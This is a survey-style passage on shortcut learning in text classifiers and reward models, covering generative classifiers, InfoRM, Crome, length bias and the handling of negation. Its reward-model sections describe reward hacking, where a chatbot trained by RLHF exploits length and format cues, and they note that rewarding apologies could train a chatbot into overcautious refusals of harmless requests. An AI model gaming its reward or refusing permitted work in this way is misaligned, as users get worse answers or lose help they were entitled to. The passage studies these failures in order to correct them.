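The models in the last two rows have the same architecture and number of parameters as the generative classifier, so size can't explain its advantage. The advantage requires predicting the text *from the label*, because the network in the last row also learns to predict text but lacks the advantage.

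However, the generative classifier's average accuracy is about 11 points lower than ERM's, and below the roughly 89% that a classifier would get by calling every comment harmless. Part of the reason may be that the generative classifier leaves out p(y), which is part of Bayes' rule. For text, Li and colleagues describe choosing the label with the lowest loss on the words alone. This treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common, although only 11% of the training comments are toxic. It therefore makes the odds of toxicity about eight times as high as the full rule would.

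As with DFR, a classifier that labels comments "toxic" more readily can have higher worst-group accuracy without relying less on identity terms, if the worst group again consists of toxic comments. Some of the gain may therefore come from the missing term. Li and colleagues show that their generative classifiers have better worst-group accuracy than ordinary ones with similar average accuracy, but they compared separately trained networks. A stricter test would be to lower the ordinary classifier's threshold for "toxic" until its average accuracy matched the generative classifier's.

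The gain is also small compared with the effect of pretraining. In UNMASK's experiments, BERT reached 59.0% on the worst group with plain ERM and 71.8% after last-layer retraining. Li and colleagues' generative text models had only 15 or 42 million parameters, and the larger one did significantly better, so a large pretrained generative classifier might do better still. Their comparison with an ordinary pretrained classifier used images.

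### When the generative advantage disappears

Modeling the whole text doesn't remove a shortcut that predicts the label. If a generative classifier's probabilities were exact, Bayes' rule would give the exact p(y|x), which ERM also approaches with unlimited data. In the toy example, the two cues would therefore get the same weights as under ERM, and test accuracy would again be 10%.

Any advantage must therefore come from differences in what the two kinds of classifier learn from limited data. Li and colleagues studied this with simple linear classifiers on artificial data. The genuine feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The shortcut has the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand other features are noise. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class, and the ordinary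 classifier is logistic regression.

With σ = 0.15, the genuine feature separates the classes perfectly. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression gave it substantial weight until it had thousands. But with σ = 0.6, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression both in distribution and OOD.

LDA overstates the shortcut because it treats a cue with only two values as if it were Gaussian. With unlimited data, it changes the log-odds of the label by 2/σ² for each unit of the genuine feature and adds or subtracts 4.44 for the shortcut. When σ is 0.15, a typical genuine feature contributes about 89, so the shortcut hardly matters. When σ is 0.6, a typical genuine feature contributes only 5.6, and a misleading shortcut causes an error 37% of the time. The correct contribution for a shortcut that is right 90% of the time is ln 9,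 or about 2.2. Logistic regression can learn this value, which would cut the error rate on examples with a misleading shortcut to 16%.

With 32 training examples, LDA tended to do better than logistic regression when the noise features were strong, because logistic regression overfitted to them, and worse when they were weak. At intermediate strengths, logistic regression did better in distribution and LDA did better OOD, as on CivilComments. A generative classifier is therefore most promising when the genuine feature is very reliable but ordinary training fails to learn it, and it offers little protection when the shortcut is the better predictor.

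### How length and format become shortcuts in reward models

A reward model gives a chatbot's answer a score that is meant to reflect how much people would like it. It is usually a large language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one people preferred. If r is the score, the model's probability that answer A beats answer B is

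P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the log loss on these probabilities. A reward model is thus a binary classifier of pairs, and it can learn shortcuts in the usual way.

Length is the best-known example. People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, so word count predicts preference even when the extra words add nothing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures lexical overlap and the number of line breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers.

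A shortcut can do more harm in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise similar, raters prefer one with 100 extra words 60% of the time. A reward model that learned this as a linear rule would add about 0.41 to the score per 100 words. An answer with 1,000 extra words would gain 4.1 points, and the reward model would assign a 98% probability that it was better. The chatbot can write longer answers than any in the training data, so RLHF itself tests the reward model on OOD inputs. When the reward rises but the answers get worse, researchers call it reward hacking.

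### Apologies and long answers in RewardBench2

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the discovery and statistical stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. They searched each of its six subsets separately. The table lists some of the features they found.

| Subset | Feature | Predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request about personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 |
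| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.83 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but the rule also requires a prompt about personal information. Refusing is often the correct response to such a prompt, so this feature may be mostly genuine. Apologetic words alone are a better candidate for a shortcut. About 89% of the safety answers that contained them were preferred, while their odds ratio implies about 24% for the rest. A reward model that learned to score answers higher just for apologizing could train a chatbot to refuse harmless requests.

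In the Focus subset, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter ones, which is the opposite of the usual bias toward long answers. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as a rediscovery of known length and format biases, but a reward model that favored long answers would do worse on this subset. For such a model, the subset would work somewhat like HANS, where following the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model trained on the subset could learn to penalize long answers, including good ones.

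Some of the other patterns probably arose by chance because the collection is small. In the Ties subset, the names of the school houses in Harry Potter predicted preference with an odds ratio of 3.6. In the subset about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features passed the tests. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on edited answers, so these are correlations in the data rather than shortcuts that a model is known to use.

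### InfoRM: a bottleneck in the reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to remove such cues without naming them. Their reward model turns each answer into a noisy vector, much as VIBERT does for a sentence, and a small network computes the score from that vector. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training maximizes

log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − β [KL(A) + KL(B)],

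where each KL term is VIBERT's compression penalty, applied to one answer.

The objective they start from is equivalent to the earlier bottleneck with a penalty of β/(1+β). With S for the noisy vector, it is I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y), which penalizes only information about the answers beyond what the label accounts for. The two are equivalent because S depends on the label only through the text, so I(X;S|Y) equals I(X;S) − I(S;Y). The objective therefore ranks cues in the same way and will keep length if length predicts preference better than quality does. The best setting in their tests was β = 0.1 with 128 dimensions. In the toy example, a penalty of 0.1 would still keep both cues.

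The first experiments simulated human judges with a reward model based on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. The researchers used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on those labels. They could then track the "true" score, given by the Vicuna-based model, during RLHF. With the standard reward model, the true score eventually fell while the learned score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. InfoRM also stayed fairly stable when the prompts came from a different dataset, while the standard model deteriorated significantly.

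In the next experiments, Vicuna-7B learned from real human preferences, and GPT-4 compared the resulting chatbots' answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the chatbot trained with InfoRM won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 54.5 won, 12.0 lost | 54.2 won, 13.3 lost | 45.1 won, 23.5 lost |
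| Standard, with penalty for changing the chatbot | 49.0 won, 19.5 lost | 44.3 won, 11.4 lost | 38.5 won, 26.3 lost |
| Average of several reward models' weights | 41.1 won, 25.5 lost | 49.3 won, 12.2 lost | 30.3 won, 29.2 lost |

InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model, but its lead was smallest on OOD prompts, where it roughly tied with weight averaging. Weight averaging has no term aimed at spurious features, so much of InfoRM's gain may come from reducing overfitting in general.

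Miao and colleagues also found that, on a dozen datasets, chatbots trained with InfoRM wrote significantly shorter answers than those trained with the standard model. This fits their claim that the bottleneck filters out length, but the answers may also be shorter because InfoRM reduced reward hacking in general. To isolate the effect of length, one would have to score answers that differ in word count but not in content.

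### The follow-up on four larger models

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with four language models of seven or eight billion parameters in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. This is a more direct test of whether a bottleneck helps large classifiers, because it includes the reward models' own accuracy on OOD benchmarks. The table gives that accuracy in percent, first for the standard reward model and then for InfoRM.

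| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 |

InfoRM did better in all 16 comparisons, by about two points on average, while accuracy on data like the training data hardly changed for most models. But the gains on RM-Bench were only 0.4 to 1.2 points. That benchmark varies the style of answers as well as their correctness, so filtering out length and format should help most there.

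InfoRM also didn't fully prevent reward hacking. On harmlessness prompts, the chatbots' answers still got somewhat worse late in training. When InfoRM was compared on these prompts with a standard reward model plus a penalty for changing the chatbot, using Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8%.

To fix this, Miao and colleagues subtract a second penalty from the reward during RLHF. They record where the chatbot's answers lie in InfoRM's vector space before reinforcement learning, then penalize new answers by their distance from that cluster, adjusted for how much the original answers vary in each direction. Answers that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking, such as overcautious or repetitive ones, were usually far from the cluster. With Llama3-8B, adding the penalty raised InfoRM's win rate on harmlessness prompts against the same kind of opponent from 25.1% to 42.1% and lowered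 its loss rate from 27.3% to 18.8%. The penalty limits how far the chatbot exploits the reward model's shortcuts but doesn't remove them from the reward model.

### Removing length directly

A known shortcut allows a more targeted correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a probe to find information about length inside a trained reward model and corrects for it. The researchers fitted the probes on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others, with 64 candidate answers each. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. When the corrected models chose the best of the 64 answers, four of the five did better on a comparison that adjusts for length.

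This is better evidence about length than the shorter answers in the InfoRM experiments, because it comes from the scores themselves. However, the original correlation was only 0.10, which means that a linear effect of length accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores, so these models had little linear length bias to remove.

### Crome: rewriting what makes an answer good

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactual examples instead of compression. Its method, Crome, first has a language model list the qualities that should determine the reward, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better one marked as preferred.

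Rewriting can still change a shortcut. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, made by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labeling the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the longer one shouldn't get a higher score. The loss on a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, which discourages the model from rewarding length, style or any other difference between the answers, and nobody has to list the shortcuts.

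However, a reward model could satisfy the ties in the neutral pairs by learning to ignore length only when an answer is off topic. It would still reward length in relevant answers, where the shortcut matters. The method therefore depends on the model applying what it learns from irrelevant answers to relevant ones.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning, though their introduction gives the average gain as 4.5%. Crome was also more robust to reworded inputs and better at picking the best of several answers, including from large pools. The result for large pools is encouraging because they are more likely to contain an answer with some rare feature that the reward model overvalues.

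Crome's gain on RewardBench is larger than InfoRM's 1.2 to 3.8 points, but the two studies used different setups, so the figures don't show which method is better. Crome also has information that InfoRM lacks, because it uses a language model to list the qualities that should matter. If that list leaves out an important quality, the reward model can't learn it from the rewritten pairs and has to learn it from the original preferences, where the shortcuts remain.

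*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model's behavior instead. It trains a language model to explain the scores, using feedback on how they change when answers are rewritten. It then uses the explanations to look for biases and builds training data to correct them. This approach tests whether a reward model responds to a suspected cue, which UNMASK did not do on RewardBench2.

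## When removing a feature does harm: negation and related cases

The word *not* predicts contradiction too strongly in NLI data, but a reader often needs it to get the label right. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow." Masking the *not* makes it impossible to tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. People also call the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" spurious, but removing it loses nothing needed for the label, because the sentence is positive whoever the director is.

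### Necessary and irrelevant features

Joshi and colleagues separate the two cases using the same two probabilities as CPNS. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing a feature would change the label, where removing it means replacing it with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Both are averages over contexts, and they define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS.

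A director's name has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), so it is irrelevant. Negation also has low PS, which makes it spurious, but its high PN makes it necessary. Under a strict reading of the definition, almost every word is spurious, because context can change its effect. Joshi and colleagues therefore suggest treating a feature as genuine if its PS is high.

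To estimate PN, they used RoBERTa to replace the feature, and then they labeled the new texts by hand. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark they had added. They used only 20 examples, so the true value for negation could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, but it is clearly not zero.

PN also depends on which word replaces the original. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor." Replacing *actor* with *teacher* in the second sentence lowers the overlap and changes the label, but it also changes who paid. Replacing "The actor" with "An actor" lowers the overlap without changing the label. Ravuru and Srivastava allowed only edits that kept the correct label, and they describe overlap and negation as logically independent of whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

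This conflicts less with Joshi and colleagues' view than it seems to. The meaning of a negation is necessary rather than any particular word, since a writer can usually express the same negation in other words. A removal method should stop the classifier from relying too much on the word while preserving the word's meaning.

### Testing a feature that the classifier should use

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label and check that the prediction flips. Changing a director's name is a suitable invariance test, but deleting *not* isn't, because a good classifier would often change its prediction.

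A test can check whether a classifier relies on a necessary feature *alone* by holding the feature fixed and varying the label, as HANS does with overlap. Other parts of the text must then change, and the classifier may fail because of the new material. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with MNLI development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

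| | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors." A low score on HANS may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. The MNLI pairs, however, may be too easy, since a negation shortcut solves about half of the training pairs that break the overlap rule.

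### Balancing the data and erasing the feature

Balancing the data makes every label equally common among texts with the feature and among texts without it. Joshi and colleagues balanced MNLI this way for overlap and for a planted "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other.

For the punctuation, accuracy was similar in both groups. For overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailed ones, even though overlap did not predict the label during training. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. Some high-overlap pairs require recognizing synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week," while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing stops overlap from predicting the label, but the model still can't learn skills that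 its training pairs don't require.

Joshi and colleagues found that erasing necessary features, such as overlap and negation, lowered accuracy more than erasing punctuation, which had little effect. They used INLP (iterative null-space projection), which trains a linear classifier to detect the feature in the representation, projects out the direction that classifier uses, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap was hard to detect, and accuracy had fallen sharply on the pairs where overlap is misleading. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed fairly steady for more rounds and then dropped suddenly.

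Their explanation is that a necessary feature affects the label in combination with other features, so erasing it also destroys those combinations. Three hundred rounds can also remove up to 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, which could do harm no matter which feature is targeted. But LEACE removes far fewer directions and still lowered BERT's score on MNLI by about 15 points.

### What a probe can show

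Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder training pushed a model away from a shortcut, the more of the shortcut its representation encoded, although one might expect a successful removal method to make the shortcut harder for a probe to detect.

Joshi and colleagues reproduced the puzzle with sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, and the presence of the symbol 2 was an irrelevant shortcut. As the shortcut's correlation with the label weakened, it became harder to extract from the network whether a 2 was present. In the other task, the presence of a 2 reversed the correct label. This information stayed easy to extract even when it was uncorrelated with the label, because it was needed to predict the label correctly.

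They then trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI with several debiasing methods. The next table shows the factor by which the representation reduces the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values, so higher numbers mean the feature is easier to extract. DFL (debiased focal loss) gives less weight to examples that a shortcut-only model gets right.

| | Negation | Overlap | Planted "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
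| ERM | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balancing | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| PoE | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| DFL | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

No method made negation or overlap harder to extract. Joshi and colleagues say that debiasing does make the punctuation harder to extract, but this is clear only for balancing and Group DRO. Even after balancing, a probe detected the punctuation with 97.7% accuracy.

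*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe for one concept gives weight to other features, even in a setup designed to favor the probe. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a representation contains the concept, and no evidence that the main classifier uses it. A removal method that relies on the probe can also erase the other features.

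### Is every correlation with a single word an artifact?

Some researchers would remove far more than negation. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a task meant to require language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. On this view, even the correlation between *amazing* and positive reviews is spurious, because a competent speaker knows that *amazing* can be negated or sarcastic. They intend this standard for measuring competence, and concede that using the word makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately.

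They also show why real datasets miss this standard. Suppose a two-label dataset would be balanced, except that its makers reject a fraction r of the negative texts containing some word. Positive texts then make up 1/(2 − r) of the texts containing that word, or 55.6% when r is 0.2. Collecting more data makes this bias easier to detect but doesn't shrink it. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, as in SNLI, and a strict correction for testing them all, about 2,000 occurrences of the word would be enough to detect it when r is 0.2.

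In SNLI, this kind of test flags even ordinary words such as *for* and *to*, which are associated with the neutral label. To test whether such words affect a classifier, Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned ALBERT model one word at a time, with the other sentence left empty. The 50 words with the strongest statistical link to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 with the weakest link did. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural.

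Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question the goal of balancing data so that no single word predicts the label. In a training set of four phrases, "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labeled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. A classifier can still memorize the word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these phrases. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that some correlations are useful defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift.

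Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that two requirements are easy to confuse: that a word carries no information about the label, and that changing the word doesn't change the label. A small dataset based on Eisenstein's example shows the difference. Every sentence has the form "The pizza was great," with *pizza* or *sushi*, *was* or *wasn't*, and *great* or *awful*. Pizza gets praise 90% of the time and sushi 10%. Writers are equally likely to express praise as "was great" or "wasn't awful," and criticism as "was awful" or "wasn't great."

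| Word | Positive share of sentences with it | Effect on the label of swapping it |
|---|---|---|
| *pizza* | 90% | Never changes it |
| *was* | 50% | Always changes it |
| *great* | 50% | Always changes it |

*Pizza* is informative although it has no effect on the label. *Was* and *great* together determine the label, but neither is informative alone. A classifier that can only add up one weight per word would learn only the dish, so it would score 90% in training and 10% on a test set where reviewers prefer sushi.

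Such an exact balance is very rare. Unless writers use negation in exactly half of their praise and half of their criticism, *was* or *great* becomes informative too. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word correlates with the label, and that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. The correlations to remove are those where the word is informative but changing it shouldn't change the label. Neither criterion alone justifies discounting negation but keeping the adjective.

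### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues turn the second requirement into a condition on the classifier. Let Z be a property that shouldn't influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Real data contain only one version of each text, so we can't directly check whether a classifier is invariant to Z. Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant classifier's predictions must follow in ordinary data, and penalize deviations from them. If the label causes the text, predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If the text causes the label and a confounder links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z across all texts.

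A penalty that pushes a classifier's predictions to be independent of negation across all examples can penalize a perfect classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava's counts imply that about 53% of MNLI pairs with a listed negation word are contradictions, compared with 28% of the rest, so a classifier that made no mistakes would predict contradiction much more often on pairs with negation. Within each label, its predictions would still be independent of negation, so a within-label penalty would not penalize it. The within-label penalty is also the one recommended in theory, because MNLI's writers started from an assigned label. In Veitch and colleagues' experiment, it greatly improved BERT's worst-group accuracy and slightly reduced its overall accuracy, while the penalty across all examples didn't help.

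The within-label penalty is weaker than counterfactual invariance, which is an advantage when handling negation. A perfect classifier incurs no penalty, even though deleting *not* often changes its prediction. Full invariance to *not* would prevent the classifier from using the word at all.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, more generally, an invariant classifier may have to discard information that is useful in every domain. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A classifier predicting helpfulness can't use the extra detail if it has to be invariant to enthusiasm. Under their conditions, invariance protects best against the worst possible shift if the association is purely spurious, as it is for a director's name.

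### Keeping the right amount of influence

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, suggest correcting a feature's influence instead of eliminating it. In their example, a rating such as "8/10" in the text of a film review can mislead a classifier when the rest of the review is mostly critical, but it helps when the rest is ambiguous.

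Their method, FEAG, first estimates τ, the average change in the correct label when the feature is added and everything else stays the same. It can then add this penalty to the training loss:

λ [f(text with feature) − f(text without feature) − τ]².

Setting τ to zero gives ordinary removal. Another version of FEAG adds or removes the feature in training texts and uses τ to choose labels for the new copies. Bansal and Sharma report that, on toxic comments and IMDB reviews, existing methods tended to raise accuracy where the shortcut is misleading but lower it overall. FEAG had the highest overall accuracy and still relied less on the shortcut than ERM.

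An average effect suits a rating better than it suits negation, because a rating usually pushes the label in one direction. In the pizza example, replacing *was* with *wasn't* turns half the sentences from positive to negative and the rest from negative to positive. The average effect is zero, so a classifier that ignored the verb would incur no penalty.

### Losing accuracy when the feature adds no information

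Removing even an irrelevant feature can lower accuracy, most obviously because the feature often predicts the right label. When Wang and Culotta removed spurious words from sentiment classifiers, AUROC rose by as much as 20 to 30 points on examples where the words misled the classifier, but fell by about 20 points on examples where they helped. There were more examples of the second kind, so the pooled score fell. IRM's strong penalty lowered pooled accuracy on the actor-name reviews for a similar reason.

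Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, describe a less obvious cause. Suppose a text has three genuine features, and the correct output is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃.

The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so it adds no information once the genuine features are known. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), which gives s = 1 and y = 2.

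Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, that set has a weight of 2 on z₁ and zero on the others. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Substituting the formula for s shows that this model in effect predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. It has the right weight for z₂, which did not vary in training, and the wrong one for z₃.

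| Test text (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Correct output | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Removing s therefore raises the error for texts that vary in z₂ and lowers it for texts that vary in z₃. The paper's discussion switches the two groups, but this result follows from its numbers. Balancing the data isn't a reliable fix, because Khani and Liang prove that removal can help or hurt even when s and y are independent in both training and test data.

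Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. Suppose a training example has z₁ = 1 and two shortcuts that also equal 1. The smallest weights that give y = 2 are 2/3 on each of the three features. Removing one shortcut raises the other's weight to 1.

The theory assumes linear regression without noise, fewer training examples than features, and the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. It also assumes that the spurious feature s depends on the genuine features in the same way at test time, so its average-error results don't cover OOD tests that break this link. If s can take any value within a suitable range, the model that uses s always has a higher worst-case error than the model without it.

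### Self-training and unequal effects

Khani and Liang propose robust self-training to keep the accuracy without using s. The model trained with s predicts labels for a large set of unlabeled texts. A new model is then trained without s on both the original labels and these predictions. In the linear example, the new model learns to predict 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ from the genuine features. Changing s alone no longer affects its output, but it keeps the first model's wrong weight for z₃.

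The experiments used small labeled sets. One task was to predict from photos whether celebrities wore lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Self-training brought the average back to 83.2% and kept most of the first group's improvement, which is better than the linear theory predicts. In an experiment with handwritten digits, removing the shortcut reduced accuracy less as the training set grew.

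Khani and Liang trained a simple word-based classifier on 500 comments that mentioned one of 17 identity terms. Replacing the terms with a placeholder lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. On harmless comments, the gap between the identities with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8. Accuracy on comments containing *gay* rose by 19 points for harmless comments but fell by 40 for toxic ones. When Ravuru and Srivastava used PoE with UNMASK's rules, it also missed more abuse of every identity group.

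Self-training raised the average only to 89.6%. Khani and Liang found that annotators had labeled some harmless comments toxic, including "username is gay." They also found comments whose toxicity depends on which identity they mention. The identity term is a necessary feature in those comments, and unlabeled data can't make up for removing it.
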